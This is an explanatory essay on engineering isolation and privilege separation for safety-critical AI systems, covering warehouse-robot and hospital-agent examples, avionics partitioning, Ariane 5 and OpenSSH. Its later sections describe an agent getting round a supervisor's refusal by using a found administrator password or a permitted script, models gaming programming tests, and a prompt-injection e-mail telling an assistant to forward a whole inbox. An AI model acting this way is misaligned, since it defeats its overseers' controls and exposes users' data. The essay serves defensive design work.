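# Isolating the safety-critical parts of AI systems, and certifying the boundary against unforeseen faults

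## What has to be kept apart in an AI system, and why

In safety engineering, isolation means designing a system so that a fault in one part cannot stop another part from working. The practice is much older than modern AI. Aircraft designers separate flight controls from cabin entertainment, and nuclear plants have protection systems that can shut down the reactor whatever the ordinary controls are doing. Isolation matters for AI because many AI systems contain a small component that must not fail and much more software that nobody can check to the same standard, and the two share a processor, a data stream or a network.

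A safety-critical component is a part whose failure can lead directly to serious harm, or that is meant to prevent such harm. Everything else is general software, which developers build and check to a lower standard. It may include the AI model itself. The boundary between the two is the set of mechanisms that should stop a fault on one side from disrupting the function on the other.

Testing alone is not a practical way to check every part of a system to the higher standard, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). A failure that would bring down an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion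 hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running at once would need more than a century. Authorities can still certify aircraft because engineers also examine the design. If an assessor starts out 95% confident that the design contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n hours. Ten thousand hours of testing can then cover the first hundred thousand hours in service, and experience in service supports the next prediction.

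A neural network's behaviour comes from training on examples, and its developers do not understand the result well enough to rule out faults by inspection.

### A warehouse vehicle and a hospital's software agent

A driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk might run three programs on one computer. The planner is a neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands. A telemetry program reports battery level and position to a server over the wireless network. The third program, the braking checker, is far smaller. It reads a laser distance sensor and the wheel speed, calculates the stopping distance, and applies the brakes when an obstacle is nearer than that. A checker is a simple component that tests the output of a complex one and substitutes a safe action when the test fails. The stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is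 the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 1.2 metres to stop.

The other example is a software agent, built on a large language model, that looks after a hospital's servers. The agent reads error reports, edits configuration files and requests commands, but it cannot run a command itself. Each request (a "tool call") goes to a supervisor, a separate program that holds the passwords, checks the request against a set of rules, and either carries it out or refuses. If the supervisor lets the wrong command through, the hospital may lose its medication records.

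The critical part may itself contain AI, even in these two invented systems, where the AI model seems to belong on the untrusted side. A laser sensor cannot tell a person from a plastic strip curtain that the vehicle may safely push through, so makers who want the vehicle to stop only for people may end up putting a vision network inside the braking checker. Likewise, no set of rules covers every harmful command, so the hospital may add a second language model to the supervisor to judge the requests that the rules miss. The AI in the critical part then needs protection, because a telemetry bug that overwrites some of the vision network's weights could be as dangerous as one that corrupts the braking formula. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI-based guards to be common, since a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the other cars somehow. They propose adding layers of simpler guards to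 watch the AI-based ones, until the whole arrangement rests on conventional engineering. Separation can protect a vision network from faults in other components, but it cannot make the network interpret what it sees correctly.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, although the words are interchangeable in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A failure is a departure from correct service, as seen from outside the system. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

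Suppose the telemetry program queues its reports whenever the wireless network drops out, and its author forgot to limit the length of the queue. The missing limit is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. Then one long outage makes the queue outgrow its own memory and overwrite a number that belongs to the braking checker, so that the stored deceleration reads 20 instead of 2. This wrong value is an error, and nobody will notice it if the vehicle is restarted at the end of the shift before the value affects braking. But if a person steps in front of the vehicle before the restart, the checker computes a stopping distance of 0.3 metres when the vehicle needs 1.2, and brakes too late, which is a failure.

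It is also a cascading failure, in which the failure of one component causes another to fail. In a common-cause failure, several components fail from one shared cause, and none of them harms the others. This would happen if a dip in the vehicle's power supply reset both the planner and the braking checker. The hospital could have a common-cause failure without any electrical fault. If the agent and the judging model inside the supervisor are copies of the same language model, an error report that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

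The distinction matters when applying ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the standard's definition of "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, an explanation by the certification firm exida, stresses that common-cause failures have no bearing on freedom from interference. A vehicle could therefore meet the definition fully and still lose its planner and its checker at the same time from a common cause.

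Engineers have to look for shared causes of failure separately, because even a rare one can make a joint failure much more likely. In the definition that Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces, failures are dependent when the probability of their occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that in any given hour the planner fails with probability one in a thousand and the checker with probability one in a hundred thousand. If these failures were independent, the chance of both in the same hour would be one in a hundred million. A single shared cause that disables both once in a million hours would make joint failure about a hundred times more likely.

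Read literally, freedom from interference covers only harm that begins with a failure. But a telemetry program can do exactly what its author intended and upload a day's camera footage so fast that the braking checker has to wait for memory. The telemetry program has not failed, yet the checker is late, and a machine moving at 2 metres per second travels another metre for each half-second of delay. In practice, engineers treat this as interference. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, lists blocked execution and badly allocated processor time alongside corrupted memory and faulty communication. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent system failures at least partly to unexpected interactions between components that each worked as specified.

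*Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured timing interference on a real machine. Robot makers used to run motor control and perception on separate computers, but they are under pressure to put both on one chip to reduce cost, weight and power consumption. The researchers timed the control loop of an industrial robot arm, which should repeat every millisecond, under a production-level mix of workloads. About one cycle in fifty was off by more than 50 microseconds, and the worst was off by 321.5. When they replayed the same workload with the control software in its own partition (a fixed share of the machine that other programs cannot use), the worst deviation fell to 32.8 microseconds.

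Neither arrangement missed a cycle entirely, so this is evidence of disturbance but not danger. A third of a millisecond would not matter for the braking checker, whose reaction time is a hundred milliseconds. The disturbance is still worrying because it required only a busy neighbouring program, not a bug, and a designer who has not separated the programs cannot put a firm limit on how bad it can get.

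### Why separation pays

Safety standards assign each component an integrity level, which sets how rigorously its makers must develop and check it. ISO 26262 has four levels, which *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the toolmaker Ansys, ranks from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Software rated "QM" ranks below all four; it follows an orderly development process but may not carry out any safety function. A car's braking software would typically rank near the top and its music player at QM. The standard does not govern warehouse vehicles, but the same reasoning would put the braking checker high and the telemetry program low. A level describes the care taken in development and does not guarantee the result; ZVEI points out that software developed to one of the four levels can still contain errors.

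Problems arise when components with different safety levels share a computer. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy for Next-Generation Heterogeneous Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2026) explains that under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers must treat all the safety functions on a shared platform as belonging to the highest level present unless they can guarantee independence. ZVEI compares the unseparated software to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and describes two solutions.

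One option is to develop all the software to the highest safety level. Designers then don't need a partitioning scheme, the software runs no slower, and the general software improves too, so this makes sense where most of the software is safety-related. Where it isn't, the approach is expensive. It also makes third-party software hard to include, because the buyer often can't find out how the supplier developed it. And because the parts aren't isolated from each other, any error that survives the careful development can spread freely.

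The alternative is to combine components with different safety levels and keep them separate, so that only the safety-critical component and the separating mechanism need the top level. ZVEI acknowledges that this makes the design more complicated, that the processor loses time whenever it switches between compartments, and that older software whose parts depend heavily on one another may need extensive rework.

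As an invented example, suppose the braking checker has 2,000 lines of code, the boundary 10,000, and the telemetry program, including its network libraries, 300,000. Separation reduces the code that must be developed to the top level from 302,000 lines (the checker and telemetry program) to 12,000 (the checker and boundary). These figures exclude the planner because its behaviour depends on millions of trained weights, and if Bloomfield and Rushby are right, those cannot currently be developed to the top level, however much is spent. A carmaker with conventional software can choose between separation and developing everything to the top level, but for a system with a large neural network, separation is realistically the only option.

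The 10,000 lines are probably an underestimate, because a boundary depends on everything beneath it. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. "Trusted" here means that the boundary depends on these parts, not that they have been shown to be reliable. On the vehicle, they include the processor's memory protection circuits, the part of the operating system that configures them, the timer that shares out processor time, and the firmware that starts the machine. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) warns that where protection relies on that firmware alone, any fault in it can undermine the entire safety model.

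The idea comes from computer security. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, traces it to a 1972 panel which proposed that one small, isolated mechanism should check every access to a computer's data. The mechanism had to be correct, impossible to bypass, and tamper-proof. The hospital's supervisor derives from this proposal. If the agent can reach a server without going through the supervisor, the supervisor's rules give no protection on that route, however good they are. Rushby also records that designers departed from the "small" part of the ideal by moving other operating-system functions inside the mechanism for speed and leaving further trusted programs running outside it.

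He adds that a mechanism of this kind can prevent wrong actions but cannot ensure right ones. Even if the vehicle's operating system keeps the telemetry program out of the braking checker's memory, the checker may still fail to brake.

### Accidents and opponents

Safety engineers and security engineers worked on boundaries separately for a long time. Safety engineers mostly assume accidental faults, such as worn parts, cosmic rays and programmers' mistakes, while security engineers assume an opponent who wants the boundary to fail. Avižienis and colleagues say the two communities followed "distinct, but convergent paths". They compare an intruder to an electrical disturbance that gets in where shielding is missing, because both can get in only if something inside the system is already deficient.

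A defence that works against accidents can nevertheless be useless against opponents. ZVEI recommends, for example, storing an important number twice, with every bit flipped in the second copy, and comparing the copies before use. A stray write from the telemetry program will almost certainly cause a mismatch, but an intruder who knows the scheme can change both copies so that they still match.

Rushby gives an example from scheduling, in which a low-priority program holds the lock on a file that a high-priority program needs. This often happens by accident, and the usual remedy is to raise the low-priority program's priority until it has finished with the file. But a program designed to keep the lock will never finish, so the operating system has to abort it.

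In these examples, probability applies differently to random faults and to opponents. Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware faults and use it in a calculation, but an opponent looks for the weakest point and can exploit it every time.

AI agents fit neither picture well. Suppose the supervisor refuses the hospital agent's request to restart a database. A conventional program would report the refusal or repeat the request forever. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks may look for another way to restart it, such as using an administrator's password from a configuration file or running a permitted script that calls the forbidden command. Some language models have behaved similarly in programming tests, making the tests pass without solving the problem, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was of the same kind.

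Failure rates for accidental faults don't predict how long the boundary will last, because the agent can keep searching until it finds a gap. A security engineer might still call the hospital case an accident, since there was no attacker. Avižienis and colleagues describe a category that comes close, the deliberate but nonmalicious fault, though they had human operators in mind. In such a fault, someone works around an unforeseen situation or breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow. Human operators do this occasionally, but an agent can do it at any hour and at computer speed.

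An attacker can also use the same route. The agent reads error reports, and anyone who can get text into an error report can put instructions there. The hospital's supervisor therefore has to withstand ordinary bugs, an agent's workarounds and deliberate attacks, and it may be unable to tell which of them produced a given request.

Certification is a formal judgement, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a system meets stated requirements. For a boundary, those requirements are based on a fault model, which lists the faults the boundary must withstand. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the people who write such a specification can omit whole classes of fault. Most lists would include a telemetry program that writes into the wrong memory, but they might well omit an agent that reaches a forbidden result through a series of permitted commands. A certificate for the vehicle's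 boundary, or for the hospital's, would therefore not show that it withstands faults missing from the list.

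## Partitioning: sharing a computer without interference

The surest way to isolate a function is to give it its own computer, and for decades aircraft makers did so. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this arrangement, called a federated architecture. The autopilot, the flight management system and the displays each had a separate computer, and exchanged little except sensor readings and control data. A fault in one function rarely reached another because they shared so little.

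Giving each function its own computer took a lot of hardware. The major functions of a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors, and one faulty processor might be enough to prevent take-off. Separation also created a safety problem. The autothrottle controlled speed and the autopilot controlled the flight path, but speed and flight path affect each other, so the two systems kept interfering with each other. Aircraft makers therefore moved towards integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer. Partitioning is meant to restore the containment lost by sharing, by preventing each program from disturbing the others' memory, timing or devices.

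Rushby's benchmark, which he calls the Gold Standard, is based on an ideal form of the old arrangement. Programs that share a computer should get "fault containment equivalent to an idealized system" in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions.

Nobody can test software on an imaginary machine, so Rushby also gives a version he credits to engineers at the avionics maker Collins. It requires that what a program does and how fast it runs "must be unaffected by the software in other partitions". If a shared computer meets this standard, a developer can test the braking checker with the other partitions empty and rely on the results when they are full. Taken literally, though, the standard would forbid one partition from sending another anything useful, and Rushby considers it unfinished for functions that communicate.

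Partitioning deals only with the extra danger that comes from sharing a computer. Neither version covers failure of the processor itself, since a function with its own computer would be just as exposed to that. The remedy for processor failure is a second computer.

### Memory and devices

The most obvious danger is that one program writes into another's memory. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

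The usual protection is a memory management unit, a circuit that checks each memory access against a table of permitted addresses. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, keeps a separate table for each partition. Other programs run in a restricted mode that prevents them from changing the tables. When the warehouse vehicle's telemetry queue outgrows its space, the circuit blocks the write and hands control to the kernel, so the braking checker's stored deceleration stays at 2. Where the hardware is unsuitable, developers can insert checks into the program's machine code instead. Rushby cites an implementation of this method that slowed programs by only 4%.

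He favours placing only a minimal kernel beneath the partitions and duplicating most operating-system services inside each one. Otherwise, the whole operating system becomes part of the trusted base.

Most processors access a device's controls through memory addresses, so the same tables can give only the checker access to the brakes. But some devices can copy data into memory themselves, which is called direct memory access (DMA), and on some machines these copies bypass the memory management unit. A faulty telemetry program could then make the wireless card overwrite the checker's code with an incoming file. Rushby suggests physically restricting the addresses the device can produce, for example by cutting or hard-wiring some of its address lines.

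When several partitions share a device, a manager in its own partition must check the commands they send to it. The Clementine spacecraft had no such check on one of its data buses. A software fault put garbage on the bus, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

### A schedule for the warehouse vehicle

Memory protection does not stop a program from using the processor for too long. The simplest defence is a fixed schedule that repeats forever, with a slot for each partition. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's schedule repeats every 50 milliseconds:

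| Slot | Partition | Longest expected run |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | braking checker | 2 ms |
| 5–40 ms | planner | 30 ms |
| 40–47 ms | telemetry | 6 ms |
| 47–50 ms | spare | |

A cluttered scene might make the planner need 60 milliseconds instead of 30. If each program ran until it finished, the planner would run until 65 milliseconds and telemetry until 71, so the checker would start 21 milliseconds late. If the planner got stuck in an endless loop, the checker would never run again.

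With partitioning, the kernel sets a hardware timer before it hands over the processor. At 40 milliseconds the timer interrupts the planner, which has run for 35 of the 60 milliseconds it needs. The kernel saves the planner's state and runs telemetry, and the checker starts at 50 as usual. The planner resumes at 55 and finishes at 80, so its steering command arrives 45 milliseconds later than normal. The checker's timing would be the same even if the planner never finished.

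The slots also limit how long the checker can take to respond. In the worst case, a person steps out just after the checker has read its laser sensor. The next reading comes 50 milliseconds later, and the checker sends the brake command within another 5. The vehicle's reaction time is assumed to be 100 milliseconds, which leaves 45 for delays in the sensor and the brakes.

The timer is not enough by itself. If the planner is holding a lock on a shared device when its time runs out, the next partition may have the processor but be unable to use the device. The processor may also stop to handle an interrupt each time a network packet arrives for telemetry, even in the middle of the checker's slot, and a broken network card could raise interrupts constantly. Rushby proposes making partitions check for their own incoming data when their turn comes, or holding back each interrupt until its partition's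 slot. Telemetry may then wait most of a cycle for its packet.

Designers who find fixed slots too rigid can let the kernel choose the next task by priority as the system runs. A well-known theorem guarantees that every task will meet its deadline if the tasks together use no more than 69% of the processor and a few other assumptions hold. A faulty partition can break those assumptions by running for longer, or becoming ready to run more often, than its developer declared. The kernel therefore has to enforce a time quota for each partition and count the time spent switching against it.

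### Messages between partitions

The planner has to send its commands across the boundary to the checker. It does this through a controlled port, a channel that the system's designers have listed in advance, with a fixed sender and receiver. The planner can write to the port's buffer, and the checker can only read it. Each pair of partitions needs its own buffer, because telemetry could overwrite the planner's commands if the two shared one.

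The checker must also never wait for a reply, since a faulty planner might not send one. It reads whatever is in the buffer, which may be old. Rushby recommends a scheme by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender attaches to each reading the time until which it will remain accurate. Suppose the vehicle's speed can change by at most 2 metres per second each second, and the checker needs to know it to within 0.1 metres per second. A perfectly accurate reading is then good for 50 milliseconds, after which the checker should treat it as missing.

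When partitions on different computers share a data bus, a faulty computer may transmit continuously and block the others. A separate guardian circuit, with its own clock and its own copy of the schedule, can cut off a computer that transmits outside its slot. None of these measures can help the checker determine whether a command sent on time and to the right address is sensible.

### What the standards require

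ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, uses the same division. Software with different integrity levels may coexist on a computer if the software's developers show freedom from interference in memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information.

The standard also calls for an analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers look for cascading failures and common causes, such as a shared power supply or software library. Freedom from interference is enough for coexistence, but a carmaker that wants to count two components as backups for each other needs independence, which also rules out common causes.

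DO-178C, the accepted guidance for airborne software, has graded levels of rigour, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. It allows software of different levels to share one computer if partitioning contains the faults. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) gives the conditions for "robust" partitioning. A partition cannot contaminate another's code, data, or input and output areas, and cannot use more than its share of common resources. A failure in hardware that serves only one partition cannot harm the others. The partitioning software should have at least the level of the most critical software it separates.

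European regulators state the aim much as Rushby does. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) calls for isolation equivalent to that of a federated system in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. Isolation in all circumstances is hard to demonstrate without a list of faults to test against.

ARINC 653, the standard most often associated with partitioned avionics, defines the interface between applications and a partitioned operating system, including the calls a program uses to send a message or wait for its next turn. Because every conforming system offers the same calls, a developer can move an application from one to another. However, an operating system could offer all of these calls and still isolate partitions badly. *Assured Partitioning for FACE Systems* (2020), by the verification company Rapita Systems, gives an example in which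 partitioning fails even though every interface call works correctly. A partition starts a DMA copy just before its slot ends, and the copy continues into the next partition's slot and slows that partition's access to memory.

According to ARINC 653 itself, compliance with the standard does not guarantee robust partitioning. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) lists questions that the standard leaves to the implementer, including how to verify that partitions are isolated in memory and how long a memory access will take. An aircraft maker needs separate evidence on each question for its particular combination of operating system and processor.

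### When partitions run at the same time

The schedule above assumes one processor core, with one partition running at a time. Most current chips have several cores. If the planner and the checker run simultaneously on different cores, they compete for whatever the cores share, and time slots on each core no longer prevent interference. Rapita considers assuring partitioning largely a solved problem on one core, but much more difficult on several.

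The planner can slow the checker through a shared cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the planner pushes the checker's data out of the cache, the checker has to fetch it again from the slower main memory. Interference can also occur at the memory controller, where requests from all the cores queue. The FAA calls any such property of the hardware an interference channel. Applicants whose software is at level A or B must identify the channels that could affect their software, deal with the interference, and verify that the remedy works. If they can demonstrate robust partitioning in both resources and time, they may test each application separately. They have to test software without this protection on the real chip with everything running together, because manufacturers keep the chip's internal mechanisms secret and a simulation may get them wrong.

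The FAA's definition of robust time partitioning is weaker than Rushby's benchmark. It allows a partition to run somewhat slower when the other cores are busy, as long as it never exceeds its allotted time. *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby's slides for an FAA workshop, reports a distinction between strict and safe protection. A component is strictly protected from another if the other cannot affect its operation, and safely protected if the other cannot affect its safety properties. The braking checker is safely protected if interference lengthens its run from 2 milliseconds to 3, because it still fits its 5-millisecond slot. Yen and colleagues' robot arm was also at best safely protected, since its timing still varied a little inside its own partition.

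Safe protection depends on knowing the worst case, which requires finding every channel. The FAA recognises that applicants may miss some. It warns that a multicore chip may contain unintended functionality, and suggests a "safety net", independent of the chip, that detects misbehaviour whatever its source. Its guidance does not cover software that moves between cores during operation, or cores that interleave several programs. The FAA says that industry and authorities have too little experience with interleaving. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) also excludes software that moves between cores. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, by Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026), aims to help assessors apply the European rules.

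### AI accelerators and shared memory

Neural networks make the problem worse because they read enormous amounts of data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured the effect on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and graphics processor (GPU) share one memory. They ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles, on the processor while a language model generated text on the GPU. The robot tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the same test caused no slowdown.

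For illustration, apply the upper figure to the braking checker. Its 2 milliseconds become 5, which fills the slot and leaves no margin.

Time slots do not help much, because the GPU keeps working after the timer takes the processor away from the planner. In Zhang and Ma's measurements, one token (a word or part of a word) took about 70 milliseconds of GPU time, which is longer than the vehicle's entire 50-millisecond schedule, and work cannot be recalled once the GPU has it. When they used the model software's own pause command whenever a robot task was active, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines, because the pause took effect only after the current pass through the network. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing blocks barely helped either, because this divided up the computing power while the programs were competing for memory.

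The Ripple scheduler limits interference by rationing the GPU's memory traffic. It estimates how long a robot task takes undisturbed and how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays it. The GPU's allowance is the spare time before the deadline divided by the delay per gigabyte. If a task takes 40 milliseconds undisturbed, its deadline is 60 milliseconds and each gigabyte delays it by 4 milliseconds, the GPU may move 5 gigabytes while the task runs. A model that reads 15 gigabytes for each token would exceed that allowance, so Ripple splits the network into groups of layers and releases a few at a time.

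Ripple kept every robot task below the target of 2% missed deadlines in all the combinations of workloads and deadlines that Zhang and Ma tried. That works well for tasks that can tolerate an occasional miss, but a braking function needs a stricter partition. A checker that runs 20 times a second and misses 2% of its deadlines fails once every 2.5 seconds on average. Ripple also bases its estimates on past behaviour, which a faulty program may not repeat.

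Chip designers can do better. Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications*, using a chip they built for cars, robots and spacecraft. With no controls, a DMA engine copying data made a time-critical program's latency 225 times as long. A circuit that splits long transfers into short ones and gives each source of traffic a fixed budget per period cut that latency by a factor of 44, to about five times the undisturbed figure. Reserving more than half of the shared cache for the critical program brought it to 75% of its undisturbed performance.

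In the second test, a critical AI workload on one accelerator ran 12.2 times slower when another accelerator was busy. Rationing traffic restored 95% of the workload's speed but slowed the other accelerator. Giving each accelerator a private path to its own memory banks restored both to full speed. The test measured only chosen workloads, so it does not prove how bad the worst case could be, but the best result came from the arrangement closest to Rushby's ideal of separate machines.

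Interference can also run in the other direction. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a neural network on a shared chip had to produce each answer within 100 milliseconds. On the GPU, 99% of answers came within 10.9 milliseconds, however busy the rest of the chip was. On the CPU under combined load, about a quarter of the answers were late, and the 99th-percentile time was 165.1 milliseconds. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Running the critical workload on the GPU avoided the interference here, but on Zhang and Ma's machine the GPU caused it. Developers who claim isolation therefore have to specify which program is protected, from which others, and on which chip.

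### Safety islands

A safety island is a small computer on the same chip as the main one, with its own clock, power supply and reset. Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) describes the island on the company's Jacinto 7 automotive chips. This island also has its own peripherals and can keep running safety functions while the main part of the chip crashes, hangs or restarts. Firewalls, which are circuits that check the address and type of each incoming request, stop less critical cores from accessing the island's memory and devices.

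The separate reset matters because the usual fix for a frozen planner is to restart it, and on an ordinary shared processor a full restart would also stop the braking checker. The separate clock and power supply remove two more shared causes of failure, although the island is still on the same silicon and circuit board as everything else and is exposed to the same temperature.

Garofalo and colleagues' chip has an island of three cores that execute the same instructions in step, so that two can outvote a faulty third. The island's private memory corrects bit errors, and no other program competes for access to it. The 2,000-line braking checker would fit easily on such an island, but the laser sensor would have to be wired directly to it. If the readings came through the main computer, a program crash there could stop the updates, and the island would keep running on schedule with old data.

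A vision network would be harder to fit on an island, because islands are small and simple by design. Garofalo and colleagues run critical AI on an accelerator outside the island, where cores can work in pairs or threes and compare results. The calculation is 1.89 times slower in pairs and 2.85 times slower in threes than when all the cores work separately. The accelerator also shares memory and connections with the rest of the chip. A maker who puts AI into the braking checker therefore needs the traffic limits and private memory paths again.

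### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's position and movement. The unit came from Ariane 4, where it had flown on 57 successful launches, according to Furniss of FlightGlobal. Part of its software aligned the instruments before lift-off. This served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the designers had kept an Ariane 4 requirement that it continue for about 40 seconds of flight.

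Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed faster. A number in the alignment function grew too large for the 16 bits reserved for it, so converting it raised an error, and the processor shut down as specified. The backup unit ran identical software and measured the same motion, and it had shut down in the same way moments before. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

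Neither memory protection nor time slots would have prevented this, because the alignment function never wrote outside its own memory or overran its time. The defect does show up under Rushby's benchmark, because if alignment had run on a separate processor, the error would have stopped that processor and the navigation function would have continued. The missing rule was that the response to an error should stop only the partition where the error arose. A partitioned operating system alone would not have enforced this rule, because engineers could still have configured it to shut down the whole computer after an arithmetic error. EASA lists improper configuration among its concerns about shared avionics for this kind of reason.

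The rules on mixing integrity levels probably would not have led anyone to separate the two functions. Both belonged to one critical unit, and a standard that requires separation only between different levels does not cover functions at the same level. Rushby recommends partitioning even functions at the same level, because showing that a program has no unintended effects is much harder than showing that it does its job.

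The backup was already in a separate unit with its own processor, so the separation between the two units came close to the Gold Standard. But it couldn't protect against a design fault that both units shared. Partitions inside each unit would still have saved the flight, because both units would have lost only a function that the rocket no longer needed. If the same conversion had been in the navigation code, both units would have lost navigation even with partitions.

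ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* proposes simpler remedies. Its first recommendation is to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need. Another is that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware has failed and a working spare is available. The board found that the Ariane programme had designed for such random hardware failures, but not for a software fault that would also disable the spare.

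## Privilege separation: dividing powers between components

Partitioning stops programs from disturbing one another, but it doesn't stop a program from misusing powers it legitimately holds. The hospital's software agent could run in its own partition and still wipe the medication records if it had the administrator's password. Privilege separation reduces this danger by splitting a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input holds few powers and a small separate part holds the rest. This limits what an attacker gains by taking over the exposed part. Privilege separation depends on partitioning, because the split gives no protection if the exposed part can write into the other part's memory.

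Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the underlying rule in 1975. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that when someone asks how a power might be misused, an auditor has fewer programs to read. (Their phrase "separation of privilege" means something else, a lock that needs two keys held by different people.)

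They also recommended denying access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because they usually block something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not think such principles could guarantee security. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it, a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Privilege separation partly addresses this problem because it can limit the consequences of a takeover that nobody anticipated.

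### How OpenSSH splits a login server

The standard example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server has to accept connections from strangers. To check passwords and open sessions, it also needs the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine. In early versions, one process did both jobs, so an exploitable bug in the code that read network packets could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

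Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided it:

1. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process.
2. The child gives up its powers. It switches to an otherwise unused user identity, and the only part of the file system it can see is an empty directory that it cannot write to.
3. The child handles everything that arrives from the network. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a message with a number for the type of request.
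4. The monitor looks up the number in a fixed table. At first the child may make only two requests, one for the parameters of the encryption and one for a signature, and each only once. Next it may ask whether a user name is valid, and only after that may it submit a password or other proof of identity. If the child makes any other request, the monitor shuts down.
5. When the monitor has confirmed the login, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor then starts a new child with that user's powers and no others.

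The design of the requests matters as much as their number. The child can request a signature made with the server's private key, but no request returns the key itself.

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the program's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Two-thirds of the code, including libraries, then ran without special privileges. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, two out of three new bugs should no longer give an attacker extra privileges.

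Actual bugs are better evidence than this estimate. The split would have contained an earlier flaw in packet handling that let strangers become superuser, and another in a compression library, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also limited the damage from bugs that nobody knew about when Provos and colleagues built it, including one that would otherwise have given superuser powers to people who had not logged in. The monitor did not have to recognise any of these bugs, because the child could make only the requests in the table, however an attacker took it over. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

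A hijacked child can still use up processor time, connect to nearby machines, or send malformed requests that might trigger a bug in the monitor. The protection also depends on the operating system keeping the child confined, which Provos and colleagues assumed.

### Why language models are harder to split

An attacker needs a programming error to take over OpenSSH's child process, but may need only a well-chosen piece of text to take over a language model. The model receives the user's instructions in the same stream of text as the e-mails, web pages or error reports it has to read, so text written by an outsider can redirect it. This is called prompt injection. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a model obey one part of its text and treat the rest purely as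 data.

The requests are also harder to judge. OpenSSH's monitor can check its own records to see whether a user has logged in. But an e-mail assistant is supposed to request that e-mails be sent, and nothing in such a request shows whether the user or an outsider prompted it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer powers tricks it into misusing its own.

Many agents in wide use don't try to separate privileges. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to files and accounts, and three similar agents. All four gave the model trusted and untrusted data in one shared text. They also enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, which is roughly like having OpenSSH's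 child process enforce its own limits.

### One e-mail task through three designs

Suppose the hospital's equipment manager tells an e-mail assistant: "Read the latest e-mail from our pump supplier and send the maintenance schedule to the engineer it names." An attacker has planted text in that e-mail telling the assistant to forward the manager's whole inbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent that reads the e-mail can also send messages, so it may follow the attacker's instruction.

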